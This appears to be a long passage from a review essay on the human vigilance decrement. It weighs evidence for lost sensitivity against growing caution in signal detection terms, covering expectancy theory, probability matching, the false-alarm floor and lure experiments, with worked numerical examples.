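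The larger groups are still enough to cast doubt on the 1977 rule. Parasuraman had found a clear difference between successive and simultaneous tasks when they were fast and sensory, but here the average loss in such tasks was 0.72 in 45 successive conditions and 0.74 in 30 simultaneous ones. Across all rows, the average was 0.65 for successive tasks and 0.63 for simultaneous tasks.

See and colleagues also used regression to test how the loss of sensitivity depended on event rate. They found a three-way interaction, in which the effect of event rate depended on both the type of comparison and the type of stimulus. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted effect size rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous symbolic tasks, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In simultaneous sensory and successive symbolic tasks, it fell slightly as events came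 faster.

Nobody had predicted this pattern from the original taxonomy, and it is hard to think of a simple reason why a faster rate would hurt people who compare lights from memory but not people who compare digits from memory. The symbolic half of the interaction may not be worth explaining, because it depends on only four conditions at slow rates. There is more evidence for the sensory half, although it includes only seven slow simultaneous conditions.

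### Why the reviews disagreed

The earlier reviewers mostly counted how many studies found a statistically significant decline. See and colleagues averaged the declines, whether or not each was significant. These methods can give opposite impressions of the same data when the experiments are small. If an experimenter compares the first and last periods for n people, an effect size of 0.71 gives a t statistic of 0.71 × √(n/2). With 12 people, t is 1.74, short of the 2.20 needed for significance. It takes 18 people to reach the threshold, and even then about half of such experiments would miss a true effect of this size. A reviewer could therefore find many studies with "no decline in d′" even if sensitivity fell in most of them.

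Low statistical power doesn't explain everything, though. If the loss had been equally common in all tasks, the significant results should have been scattered among them. Instead, Parasuraman and Davies found them only in fast successive tasks. That could have been partly luck, since they were searching existing results for a pattern and had four features to try. But Parasuraman found the same pattern in two new experiments, which makes luck less likely.

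The tasks had probably changed as well. Of the 136 conditions in the table, 110 had high event rates. Once researchers knew that fast events could reduce sensitivity, those who wanted to study the loss had a good reason to use them. They could also produce it in simultaneous tasks by using blurred digits and other degraded images. If the tasks did change in this way, the average of 0.71 reflects what researchers chose to test in the 1980s and is a poor guide to how often sensitivity declines in ordinary inspection or monitoring work, which was closer to what Swets had asked. This would not explain the 0.91 for slow simultaneous sensory tasks, but that figure comes from only seven conditions and may not need much explanation.

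A more serious possibility is that some of the declines in d′ were not real. If watchers make almost no false alarms to begin with, their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Averaging over 138 conditions doesn't help if many of them share this problem. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attributed the decrement to growing caution in at least one kind of task with a continuous stream of events.

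If the calculated values of d′ are taken at face value, the claim that sensitivity falls only in fast successive tasks is wrong. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that faster events bring a larger loss when people must compare a sight or sound with a remembered standard. The average loss in the table is 0.38 for slow tasks of this kind and 0.72 for fast ones, and the regression, Parasuraman's experiments and Jane Mackworth's work with flashes show the same pattern. Parasuraman's finding that caution grows in every type of task also stands, because See and colleagues analysed only sensitivity.

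### Memory or time pressure?

Even if the narrower claim is true, memory may not be the cause of the loss. Successive judgments may take longer than simultaneous ones. Experimenters usually show every stimulus for the same length of time and count a response as a hit only if it comes before a deadline. If successive judgments are already slower and people slow down further as the watch goes on, more of their correct responses will come too late in the successive task.

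Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) tested this with 57 students in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*. Every two seconds for 40 minutes, two letters appeared far enough apart that the students had to move their eyes to read both. Each letter was a p or a d, in red or blue. In the simultaneous task, the signal was a pair that differed in letter or colour. In the successive task, it was a red p with a blue d, a combination the students had to remember. Beforehand, a ten-minute procedure set how long the letters stayed on screen for each student, based on how quickly they could do the task.

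Gartenberg and colleagues found a steeper decline in the successive task only when they applied a response deadline in the analysis. Without one, they found no difference between the tasks. Eye tracking showed the same kind of slowing in both. The students took longer to move their eyes from one letter to the other, and longer to respond after looking at the second.

Time pressure might therefore account for some of the earlier results. It should be worst when events come quickly and each takes a long time to judge, which are the conditions in which Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity. But the evidence that the two tasks decline equally isn't very strong. Each student saw only ten signals per ten-minute block, and fewer than 30 students did each task, so chance could hide a difference of up to about ten percentage points between the two declines.

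The usual simultaneous tasks may also have been too easy for a fair comparison. Gartenberg and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Grubb and others that used symbols on a simulated aircraft display. When the simultaneous task was unusually demanding visually, it produced a steeper decline than the successive one. This is consistent with the result for blurred digits, and suggests that having to remember a standard is only one of several things that can make a discrimination hard to sustain.

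### Symbolic tasks

Researchers have hoped to learn where the loss of sensitivity occurs by comparing sensory tasks with symbolic ones, in which the symbols are easy to read but hard to interpret. If sensitivity declines because the eyes or ears respond less well to repeated stimulation, it should stay stable in symbolic tasks. If attention in general is the problem, sensitivity should decline much the same in both. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley call the results "wildly inconsistent" in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*.

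In 1984, Joel Warm and colleagues got an unusual result when they showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time, as it normally does, when the signal was a pair whose digits differed by no more than one, but it gradually rose when the digits also had to add up to something between 4 and 14. This rise became known as a vigilance increment. Perhaps the harder rule kept people interested, or they were still getting better at applying it.

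In 1987, Loeb and colleagues failed to reproduce the 1984 increment with other complex tasks. According to National Academies Press, they found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level. Beyond that, performance got worse and the decrement returned. See and colleagues' meta-analysis suggested that an increment might occur only under very select conditions. The 1984 result is not enough to conclude that making a job more complicated keeps people alert.

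Other symbolic experiments have produced small declines, none at all, or the ordinary decrement. In *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, a 1987 thesis, people made successive judgments about verbal material. Hits fell substantially at 30 events a minute. At 15 a minute they stayed high, but responses slowed. False alarms fell at both rates, so the fall in hits at the fast rate doesn't show that sensitivity declined, although the pattern resembles the familiar effect of event rate.

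Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of the reported losses of sensitivity in symbolic tasks are artefacts. The overlapping curves of signal detection theory don't suit a task in which nobody who is paying attention mistakes a 7 and an 8 for digits that differ by more than one. Errors are more likely to be guesses or slips of the finger. Suppose a watcher misses 5% of signals early on and 20% later, entirely through inattention, and presses the key by mistake on 0.5% of non-signals throughout. By the standard formula, d′ falls from 4.2 to 3.4, although the digits are as easy to tell apart as before.

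Some tasks that researchers called symbolic may also have been difficult mainly because the symbols were hard to see. Mouloua and Parasuraman (1995) had people look for lowercase letters in a stream of capitals. The decline was worse when other letters surrounded the relevant one, or when it appeared unpredictably at the edge of vision, which suggests that the difficulty was in seeing the letters. The task with blurred digits is also hard to classify. Klein and Feltmate use it to illustrate See and colleagues' symbolic category, while Gyles and colleagues list the 1983 experiment among sensory tasks because the digits differ in shape. Because researchers disagree about how to classify such an important experiment, the difference between 0.47 and 0.74 in the two large simultaneous groups of the meta-analysis is hard to interpret.

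Gyles and colleagues designed a task to avoid both problems. People saw a column of four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds, or 40 columns a minute. The numbers in each column came from one of two overlapping bell curves with different averages. One in five columns came from the signal curve, and people had to press a key when they thought they saw one. The digits were easy to read, but the evidence was uncertain, as signal detection theory requires. People had to compare each column with their memory of what a signal column looked like, so this was a fast successive task, the kind in which the original taxonomy allowed for a loss of sensitivity.

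They fitted a model to data from the first and last four minutes, allowing for moments of inattention in which people guessed. These moments became more frequent, and people became less likely to guess that a signal was present. But when people paid attention, their estimates of the average became more accurate, perhaps because they were still learning the task. These changes partly cancelled out, so detection changed little. The ability to discriminate therefore improved slightly in this task.

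## Why do watchers become more reluctant to report a signal?

Parasuraman found growing caution in every type of task he tried, including those in which sensitivity held steady. The cause is therefore probably something that nearly all vigilance tasks share, and the obvious candidate is the rarity of signals. People may start a watch expecting more signals than they will get. As they learn how few there are, they have good reason to require more evidence before reporting one.

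### How cautious should a watcher be?

By the formula given earlier, the best value of β, written β*, is the odds against a signal, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the ratio of the stake on a non-signal to the stake on a signal. Here p is the share of events that are signals.

Suppose a watcher has a d′ of 2 and the two stakes are equal. If half the events are signals, β* is 1 and the best cutoff is midway between the two curves, so the watcher reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals. If only 2% of events are signals, β* is 49. Since ln β = c · d′, the best cutoff moves up by 3.89/2, or about 1.95 standard deviations, and the watcher reports about 17% of signals and about 0.2% of non-signals. If the watcher trained on the first mixture and then adapted fully to the second, their hit rate would fall by 67 percentage points with no loss of sensitivity.

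In 1,000 events with 20 signals, this adaptation reduces the watcher's errors from about 159, nearly all of them false alarms, to about 18. A watcher who reported nothing would make 20 errors, by missing every signal. When signals are this rare and this hard to tell apart from other events, a watcher minimizes errors by reporting almost nothing.

A watcher should be less cautious when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, and correct responses earn no separate reward, the ratio of the stakes is 1/49 and β* returns to 1. The watcher should then report as readily as if half the events were signals and both errors were equally bad.

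### Expectancy theory

James Deese proposed in 1955 that the watcher is "continuously performing a kind of averaging of previous input" (quoted by Klein and Feltmate). The watcher uses this average to predict when signals will come, and detects them better when expecting them. C. H. Baker developed the idea in 1959. He argued that expectations depend on how strong the signals are, how often they come, and whether the watcher gets feedback, according to *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* by Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues.

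The theory originally concerned the timing of signals as well as their overall frequency. If signals come every two minutes on average, the watcher should expect another less just after one has appeared than as two minutes approach. Reece describes a 1963 test by McGrath and Harabedian in which people watched a light and listened to a tone for occasional increases in strength. The gaps between signals ran from 9 to 300 seconds. For one group, all gap lengths were equally common, so a signal became more likely the longer people waited. After 60 seconds without one, the chance of a signal in the next ten seconds was about 4%, and after 250 seconds it was 20%. Detection improved as the gap lengthened. For the other group, nearly half the gaps were shorter than a minute, and detection got worse as the gap lengthened, though the effect was weaker.

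This is good evidence that people learn when to expect signals, but other studies that Reece cites failed to find the predicted relation between detection and the length of the gap. Even where the relation holds, it doesn't explain why detection falls over an hour, because a watcher who learns the pattern correctly should get better.

Baker explained the decline as a vicious circle. Without feedback, watchers can count only the signals they notice. Each miss lowers their estimate of how common signals are, which makes them less ready for the next signal, so they miss more. In 1971 Broadbent restated this in terms of the criterion, β. He set β at (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of a signal, and left payoffs out. An ideal observer of rare signals reports fewer than occur. If the observer treats those reports as a count of the real signals, the estimate of p falls and β rises again.

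The circle can have a strong effect. Suppose the watcher with a d′ of 2 trains on events of which 50% are signals, then watches a stream in which 2% are. After every 1,000 events, they take the proportion they reported as signals, rightly or wrongly, as their new estimate of p and set β accordingly.

| Events | Assumed share of signals | Hits | False alarms | Reports made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 50% | 84% | 16% | 172 |
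| Second 1,000 | 17% | 59% | 3.7% | 48 |
| Third 1,000 | 4.8% | 31% | 0.6% | 12 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 1.2% | 12% | 0.07% | 3 |

The first few revisions correct an overestimate. Then the estimate drops below the true value of 2% and keeps falling, because the watcher never finds out about the missed signals. Real watchers presumably don't revise their estimates so mechanically, or they would all stop reporting within a few hours. But the example shows why a correction can go too far, and why feedback might help.

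### Experiments on training and signal frequency

If expectations matter, training should affect the watch that follows. W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley tested this in studies published in 1964 and 1967, one using the brightness of lights and the other the loudness of sounds. People trained with signals making up either 18% or 2% of events, then did a longer session at one of those two rates. For a watcher with a d′ of 2, when misses and false alarms matter equally, the best criterion gives about 60% hits at 18% signals and 17% at 2%. Someone who trains at the higher rate and watches at the lower one could therefore show a large decrement just by adapting to the lower rate.

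Reece reports that people who had trained at 18% detected more signals in the main session than people who had trained at 2%. Detection declined most in the two groups whose signal rate changed after training. Expectancy theory predicts the decline after a change from 18% to 2%. But it also predicts that people who went from 2% to 18% would become readier to report as they noticed the extra signals, so their detection should have risen. Reece mentions the suggestion that violated expectations harm performance whether signals are more or less frequent than expected. This would make the theory fit the result, but it would also make the theory vaguer.

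Trainers have a reason to pack a short practice session with signals, since trainees would otherwise see only one or two. Such a session could make performance in the first minutes of the watch look unusually good and exaggerate the decline that follows.

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied the signal rate, using the rows of disks described earlier. Five separate groups watched for 40 minutes, with signals making up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of events. Detections and false reports both rose with the share of signals, and the analysis indicated a change in β but not in d′, meaning that watchers were more cautious when signals were rarer. Klein and Feltmate describe the criterion as shifting "from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased", which is the wrong way round. This is probably a slip in the wording, since they also say that hits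 and false alarms both increased with signal probability. They add that β rose more over time in the groups with rarer signals, which fits the idea that those groups had more adjusting to do.

*Signal Probability and Vigilance* compares people who saw different signal rates. Changing the rate during a watch is a more direct test. In *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring* (1973), Williges had 48 people watch a glowing panel for an hour and report the longer changes in brightness. One group saw one signal for every nine non-signals throughout, another saw equal numbers throughout, and a third began at one to nine and ended at equal numbers. In the first group, detection declined as usual and β rose markedly. In the other two, β stayed low and fairly constant. Williges calculated β only for the harder version of the task, which half the people did, so each group's β probably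 comes from about eight people.

Reece ran a similar experiment with sounds. When she raised the share of signals during the session, listeners became less cautious and the decrement shrank. Her control groups, which had a constant share of signals, showed a decrement on each of the first three days but held steady on the fourth and fifth. This should happen if people gradually learn the true rate and stop overestimating it at the start of each session. It might also happen if the task becomes easier with practice, and with only four people per group, the result is weak evidence.

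More frequent signals also make a dull task less dull, so people in both experiments might have kept detecting them because they stayed awake. β can't fully separate the two explanations, because inattention also raises calculated β, as in the earlier example of a watcher who ignored 19% of events.

Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower range of signal rates in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*. Fifty-six people watched a stream of images for the ones that stayed on screen longer. Each person did three versions, with signals making up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. Detection and d′ fell over time and the criterion became stricter, and the decrement persisted despite these modest changes in signal rate. The range may have been too narrow to affect the decline much, since going from 10% to 20% lowers β* only from 9 to 4, compared with a drop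 from 49 to 1.8 across Baddeley and Colquhoun's groups. Participants may also have carried their expectations from one version to the next.

More frequent signals also raised d′ somewhat in the 2025 experiment, as they had in Loeb and Binford's 1968 study of lights and sounds. A change in expectations alone shouldn't have this effect. More frequent signals may have helped people stay attentive, and fewer lapses would raise the calculated d′.

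The same laboratory's 2026 experiment helps rule out another explanation, that people grow more cautious because they tire of pressing the button. Skinner and colleagues had people judge every image as short or long, so that reporting a signal took no more effort than reporting its absence. Correct and incorrect "long" answers both still became less frequent, and the criterion still became stricter. People also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this wasn't the main source of the shift.

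### Results that expectancy doesn't explain

A short rest restores detection, which then declines again. Reece considers this a problem for expectancy theory, and it is probably the most serious one. A rest gives watchers no new information about how common signals are, so those who have learned that signals are rare should come back just as cautious. Unless people forget the rate during a short break, at least part of the decline must have a different cause.

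Simpson reported another awkward result in 1967: β still rose and detection still declined when signals made up more than half of all events. On Broadbent's account β should have fallen, because an ideal observer reports common signals more often than they occur and should become steadily laxer. Reece thinks a looser version of expectancy theory could accommodate this result. Perhaps it could if people expected even more signals than they got, but a theory that allows that assumption could fit almost any result.

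In Colquhoun's 1961 experiment, which also lasted 40 minutes, detection declined when half the events were signals but not when one in twelve was. Expectancy theory predicts the reverse. Reece doubts that the session was long enough, though hits fell in a session of the same length in 1969. Stroh (1969) found no significant effect of signal probability. If he scored performance by d′, as he did when testing event rates, his result doesn't contradict the theory, because expectations are supposed to change the criterion, which d′ does not measure.

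### Craig and probability matching

A. Craig proposed in 1978 that watchers try to report signals about as often as they think signals occur, which psychologists call probability matching. Their expectations would then change the criterion, but may not bring it to the ideal value. Craig measured matching with the ratio of responses to signals. If a watcher makes 30 reports, right or wrong, while 20 signals occur, the ratio is 1.5. On Craig's account, watchers begin with a ratio above 1 because they overestimate how common signals are, and the ratio falls towards 1 as they learn the true rate.

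If the watcher with a d′ of 2 and 2% signals makes as many reports as there are signals, β is about 12, with 40% hits and 1.2% false alarms. This is much less cautious than the ideal observer, who makes only a quarter as many reports as there are signals. A watcher who started with habits suited to 50% signals would at first make 8.6 reports per signal, and hits would fall from 84% to 40% as that ratio fell to 1.

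Craig examined 30 published studies and, according to Klein and Feltmate, found strong support for the idea that people at first overestimate how often signals occur and then correct themselves. Klein and Feltmate regard this as a major contributor to the rise in β. Fraulini and colleagues, however, say that Craig saw matching as an unfortunate by-product of poor training, and that such training isn't typical of vigilance tasks. But if training were usually good, it is hard to see why so many of the 30 studies would fit Craig's account. Reece's control groups needed three days to lose their decrement, which also suggests that an ordinary practice session is not enough.

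Matching doesn't explain every case. In Jane Mackworth's hour-long task with the unmarked continuous clock, there were about 30 signals every ten minutes, and people began with 72% hits and about four false alarms in that time. Their ratio of reports to signals was therefore already below 1 at the start, at about 0.86, and it moved further from matching, to about 0.72, by the end. This was one of the tasks in which d′ fell, so some other process was probably reducing their detections.

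### When is growing caution a mistake?

The same shift can be sensible or very harmful, depending on how much harm a miss does. The table gives the results for 1,000 events, 20 of them signals, and a watcher with a d′ of 2. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 49.

| Watcher | β | Hits | Errors | Cost if a miss costs 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still expects 50% signals | 1 | 84% | 159 | 311 |
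| Matches reports to signals | 12 | 40% | 24 | 599 |
| Minimizes errors | 49 | 17% | 18 | 813 |
| Never reports | – | 0% | 20 | 980 |

If all errors are equally bad, the watcher in the first row is raising far too many alarms and needs to become more cautious. But if misses are much worse than false alarms, that watcher already has the best criterion. Correctly learning how rare signals are would then make the outcome worse, unless the watcher also considered how bad a miss is.

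People don't seem to adjust their criterion reliably to payoffs. In 1972, Guralnick had one group gain or lose a point for every right or wrong answer, while another gained or lost ten points on signals and one on non-signals. The optimal criterion, β*, was a tenth as high for the second group, but the two groups performed almost identically. Reece points out that the incentive was weak, since the points counted only towards a $25 bonus for the top scorer over eight sessions. Williges found in 1971 that signal probability affected β but payoffs had no significant effect, even though people knew both.

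Levine found in 1966 that payoffs did affect β. It rose to a very high level by the end of the session when the penalties for errors were large, and rose less when they were small. This is strange, because raising the penalties for misses and false alarms together should leave the ideal β roughly where it was, and raising the penalty for misses alone should lower it. Levine hadn't told people how common the signals were, which may be why penalties mattered more than in Williges's experiment. Perhaps people who fear mistakes become reluctant to report a signal, although missing one is just as much a mistake.

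Growing caution also leads to unnecessary misses if signals become more common after the watcher has adapted. Suppose signals rise from 2% to 20% of events, but the watcher who has settled at a β of 49 doesn't adjust. The watcher would catch 62% of the signals with the best criterion, but still catches 17% and reports 3.6% of all events. Someone relying only on those reports would think signals were still rare and had become only modestly more common.

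### Does the criterion move at all?

In 1998, J. D. Balakrishnan raised the objection mentioned earlier, that β misdescribes how watchers decide and that their criteria aren't really biased. A watcher with a β of 49 answers "no" to an event even if the evidence is ten times as probable from a signal as from a non-signal. Such events lie just below the cutoff, so the watcher should be least sure about them. An experimenter can test for this bias by collecting confidence ratings and, for each answer at each level of confidence, dividing the share of signals that received it by the share of non-signals that did. With such a bias, the ratio for unsure "no" answers should be well above 1. For instance, the half standard deviation just below the cutoff contains 16% of the signals and 0.6% of the non-signals, a ratio of about 28. In Balakrishnan's data, the ratio crossed 1 where the answers changed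 from "no" to "yes", as it would for an unbiased watcher. He suggested that rarer signals might change the relative widths of the two curves, or the rule by which people decide that they have seen enough.

In response to the challenge, Kornbrot compared the standard measures with Balakrishnan's and proposed new measures of bias based on areas. Weidemann and Mueller (2008) replied more directly in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*. They argued that people's confidence ratings are noisier than their yes-or-no answers, and that this noise can hide a biased criterion. In the extreme case where confidence had nothing to do with the evidence, every grade of "no" from the watcher with a β of 49 would have the same ratio, 0.83 (83% of signals over 99.8% of non-signals), and every grade of "yes" would have a ratio above 100. The ratio would cross 1 exactly where the answer changed, so Balakrishnan's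 test would find no bias.

Balakrishnan and J. A. MacDonald answered that the same pattern appears when experimenters use response times instead of collecting confidence ratings. Weidemann and Mueller then generated response times at random, making them only slightly more variable for wrong answers than for right ones, and reproduced the main pattern. They concluded that the pattern can't rule out a movable criterion, but they didn't claim to have shown that people use one.

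This seems right, but their simulations made one type of event only twice as common as the other, and a criterion as strict as 49 would be harder to hide. Even if the watcher gave an "unsure" rating at random to three in ten of the remaining "no" answers, the ratio for unsure "no" answers would still be about 1.2. Only very large noise would conceal so strong a bias, so Balakrishnan's results are still a reason to distrust the very high values of β from some vigilance experiments.

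This dispute affects Craig's evidence less, because his ratio only requires counting reports and signals. Fraulini and colleagues say that he was dissatisfied with how poorly measures of bias predicted behaviour. If people make fewer reports of both kinds as they learn how rare signals are, they have become more reluctant to report in the ordinary sense, whether or not a cutoff has shifted. Counting reports doesn't rule out inattention, however, because an inattentive watcher also makes fewer reports.

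## Can a change in caution be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity?

Most of the evidence for declining sensitivity consists of calculated values of d′ or similar measures, which can be wrong when watchers make almost no false alarms. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that this had happened in much of the recent research, and that growing caution might explain the apparent losses. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Klein and Feltmate, that the idea of a decrement due mainly to lost sensitivity "has little basis in empirical fact".

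### The false-alarm floor

A conservative shift normally lowers both hits and false alarms, and d′ stays the same because the two changes cancel out in the formula. But a watcher who makes no false alarms to begin with can't make fewer, so only hits fall and the calculated d′ drops.

Suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 3.5 throughout and sees 200 non-signals in each block. In the first block, the cutoff is 3.25 standard deviations above the non-signal average, so the watcher reports 60% of signals. Only about one non-signal in 1,700 exceeds this cutoff, an average of 0.12 false alarms per block. The watcher then becomes more cautious and raises the cutoff to 3.55. Hits fall to 48%, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.04. About 86% of such watchers would make no false alarms in either block.

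Since z(0) is minus infinity, researchers usually add half a false alarm to a count of zero and one event to the total, which here gives 0.5/201, or about 0.25%, in both blocks. Calculated d′ then falls from 3.06 to 2.76, although the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

| | Hits | False alarms per 200 non-signals | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, first block | 60% | 0.12 on average | 3.50 | 1.50 | 191 |
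| True values, later block | 48% | 0.04 on average | 3.50 | 1.80 | 545 |
| Calculated values, first block | 60% | 0, corrected to 0.5 in 201 | 3.06 | 1.28 | 50 |
| Calculated values, later block | 48% | 0, corrected to 0.5 in 201 | 2.76 | 1.43 | 52 |

The measures of caution are also wrong. Calculated c rises by only half as much as it should, and β hardly changes. A researcher who looked at d′ and β would conclude that the watcher had lost sensitivity and was no more cautious, when in fact the watcher had only become more cautious.

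Some researchers use A′ instead, an estimate of the area under the ROC curve that needs no correction when there are no false alarms. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell signals from non-signals and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. (Fraulini and colleagues describe lower values as better, which is the wrong way round.) If the hit rate H is higher than the false-alarm rate F, the formula is:

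A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

When F is zero, the formula for A′ reduces to 0.75 + H/4. A′ then depends only on the hit rate, so any fall in hits lowers it, whatever the cause. In the example, A′ falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

The problem nearly disappears when the discrimination is harder. With a true d′ of 2, the same shift would still lower hits from 60% to 48%, but false alarms would drop from about eight to about four per 200 non-signals. Calculated d′ would fall only from 1.98 in the first block to 1.96 in the second. This is a good reason to follow Swets and Kristofferson's advice to keep d′ between 1 and 2. Thomson, Besner and Smilek complained that modern vigilance tasks are often too short or too easy to produce enough false alarms.

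### An experiment with lures

They tested their argument with a task designed to produce more false alarms. People read a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal, such as a cougar or a llama. Each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a gap of 1.1 seconds, so people read about 46 words a minute. The task had five blocks of 100 words, each with 10 names of four-legged animals, and took about 11 minutes. Participants did it online.

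For one group, the other 90 words in each block were ordinary nouns such as "apple" and "phone". For the other group, 10 of those 90 were lures, the names of animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". Someone reading quickly might well respond to "lobster", but hardly anyone would mistake an apple for a four-legged animal. Lures were exactly as common as signals, so the two could be compared fairly. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues give the number of participants as 133 in one table and 113 in another.

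Hits and false alarms fell over time, and people in both groups became more cautious. When Thomson, Besner and Smilek calculated A′ from responses to all the words, it fell sharply. When they compared signals with lures alone, people still became more cautious, but neither A′ nor d′ fell significantly.

Growing caution alone could produce this pattern. Suppose signals and lures are 2 standard deviations apart, and nobody ever responds to an ordinary noun. People respond to 84% of signals and 16% of lures at first, then to 69% and 7% once they become more cautious. Comparing signals with lures gives a d′ of 2 both times. But lures are a ninth of the non-signals, so the overall false-alarm rate is 1.8% at first and 0.7% later. When the formula uses those rates, d′ falls from 3.11 to 2.94.

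The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change in caution can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, but weaker evidence that people kept all of their sensitivity. Each person saw only 10 lures per block, so their false-alarm rate for lures could only change in steps of ten percentage points, and a modest loss would have been hard to detect.

### The reply from Fraulini and colleagues

In 2017, Fraulini and colleagues objected, among other things, that Thomson, Besner and Smilek had neglected most of the earlier literature and given too little weight to See and colleagues' meta-analysis. Klein and Feltmate agree that the 2016 article omits a great deal, though they note that its title refers only to "modern" vigilance tasks. But citing the meta-analysis doesn't answer the argument about false alarms, which applies to the meta-analysis's average as much as to the individual results.

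In their meta-analysis, Fraulini and colleagues report that signal strength did not significantly predict how much sensitivity declined. If most of the declines had come from the false-alarm floor, they should have been larger with strong signals, because people make fewer false alarms when signals are easy to recognize. This is only slight evidence against the floor as the main explanation, because real losses may have been larger with weak signals, and the two effects could then have cancelled out.

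The other evidence they cite is less helpful. In a 1997 study by See and others, changing the strength of the signal changed the ROC plots as signal detection theory predicts. This supports using d′ to measure how easy signals are to detect, but doesn't show that d′ falls with time. Fraulini and colleagues also cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, especially in successive tasks. That could reflect a loss of sensitivity, but people who had stopped trying might show the same slowing.

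They objected to the lure task because it had three kinds of word instead of two. They thought people might need one cutoff between ordinary nouns and lures and another between lures and signals, and that there would be three values of d′ to consider. But people could only respond or not respond, which requires only one cutoff. The distance between the signal and lure curves also doesn't depend on whether there is a third curve further down the scale. The objection would be stronger if people judged each word in two steps, first whether it was an animal and then whether it had four legs, because a single scale of evidence might not describe that process well.

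They added that, according to resource theory, reading so many ordinary nouns should have used up the attention that people needed to tell signals from lures. This weakens their argument, because sensitivity should then have declined in the comparison between signals and lures, where Thomson, Besner and Smilek found no significant decline.

Fraulini and colleagues had better reason to doubt how widely the result applies. Most evidence for a loss of sensitivity comes from sensory tasks, whereas these words were easy to read and the hard part was judging their meaning. The task was also much shorter than a traditional watch of half an hour or more, although they acknowledge that other experimenters have found decrements in 12 minutes or less. Sensitivity may hold steady when people judge the meaning of words for 11 minutes and still decline when they compare faint lights for an hour. Fraulini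 and colleagues also worried that the experimenters had no control over where people did the task or what else they were doing during it.

Fraulini and colleagues also complained that Thomson, Besner and Smilek had ignored expectancy theory and misread Craig's work on probability matching. That may be a fair criticism of their scholarship, but expectancy theory explains why watchers become more cautious. It therefore supports the case Fraulini and colleagues were trying to rebut, and gives no reason to think that sensitivity falls.

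Their best point was that a lack of false alarms distorts measures of caution as well as sensitivity, so researchers can't dismiss a loss of sensitivity just because false alarms were rare. The values of c and β in the table show this distortion. In that example, the distortion hides much of the growth in caution, so correcting this would make growing caution look like a stronger explanation. But a real loss of sensitivity could have produced the same data. If the cutoff had stayed at 3.25 and true d′ had fallen to 3.2, hits would also have dropped to 48%, and most watchers would again have made no false alarms.

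It would be hard to separate the two explanations even with a large experiment. A hundred such watchers would make about 12 false alarms in total in the first block. In the later block they would make about 4 if they had become more cautious and about 12 if they had lost sensitivity, a difference barely larger than chance could produce. The floor on false alarms therefore leaves many reported losses of sensitivity unproven, though they may be real.

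### The same task in the laboratory

Claypoole and four colleagues, who wrote the reply, then repeated the experiment under controlled conditions and published the results in 2018. They obtained the original word lists from Thomson and tested 130 students, 67 on the standard task and 63 on the version with lures. The students switched off their phones, handed over their watches and sat in private cubicles.

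Hits again fell over time, as did false alarms, and responses slowed. Hits fell slightly but steadily in the standard task. In the lure task, they fell sharply at first but partly recovered after the third block. People became more cautious by both measures that Claypoole and colleagues calculated from all the responses.

The results for sensitivity differed from those online. When Claypoole and colleagues used all the words, both A′ and d′ rose significantly during the task, whereas A′ had fallen in the original experiment. A′ also rose significantly when they compared signals with lures alone. They write in their abstract that the original results were replicated with the "nonparametric" and "corrected" measures, meaning A′ and the comparison with lures. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that overall A′ rose in one experiment and fell in the other, which they call perhaps the greatest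 disparity.

Students were probably still learning the task during the first block. After responding to "canary" a few times, a student may realize that they need to read more carefully, and then make fewer false alarms without missing many more signals. This improvement could hide a simultaneous loss of sensitivity, so the replication doesn't show that sustained reading is harmless. It does make it less likely that online testing produced the original result, because people in the laboratory also became more cautious and showed no sign of becoming less sensitive to the difference between signals and lures. But it didn't reproduce the most striking part of the original demonstration, the apparent loss of sensitivity over all the words.

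The laboratory group also found that people detected fewer signals when there were lures. Claypoole and colleagues suggest that lures may therefore affect both caution and sensitivity, which is a drawback of adding lures to get more false alarms. Distinguishing llamas from lobsters is harder than distinguishing llamas from apples, and performance may not decline in the same way on the two tasks.

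### Better and worse measures of sensitivity

Researchers can't always redesign the task, so their choice of measure matters. In 2021, Jason McCarley, Yusuke Yamani and Shannon Gyles compared several measures by simulating watchers with known sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, regardless of the true d′.

A′ can fall when only caution has changed, even if there are plenty of false alarms. If a watcher's d′ stays at 2 while c rises from 0 to 1, hits fall from 84% to 50%, false alarms fall from 16% to 2.3%, and A′ falls from 0.91 to 0.86. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the error is in the formula. Gyles and colleagues point out that A′ makes assumptions about the shape of the evidence curves, and that guessing violates them, although researchers often choose A′ because it supposedly makes none.

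Some apparent losses of sensitivity are small enough that growing caution could explain them. Klein and Feltmate describe their own study using a modified version of the ANTI-Vea, an attention test in which people sometimes have to report that an arrow is slightly out of line. Over time, people became more cautious and A′ declined from about 0.905 to 0.886. A watcher with a constant d′ of 2 would show the same decline if c rose from 0 to about 0.6. Another group had found a decline of about 0.02 with the original test, though it wasn't statistically significant.

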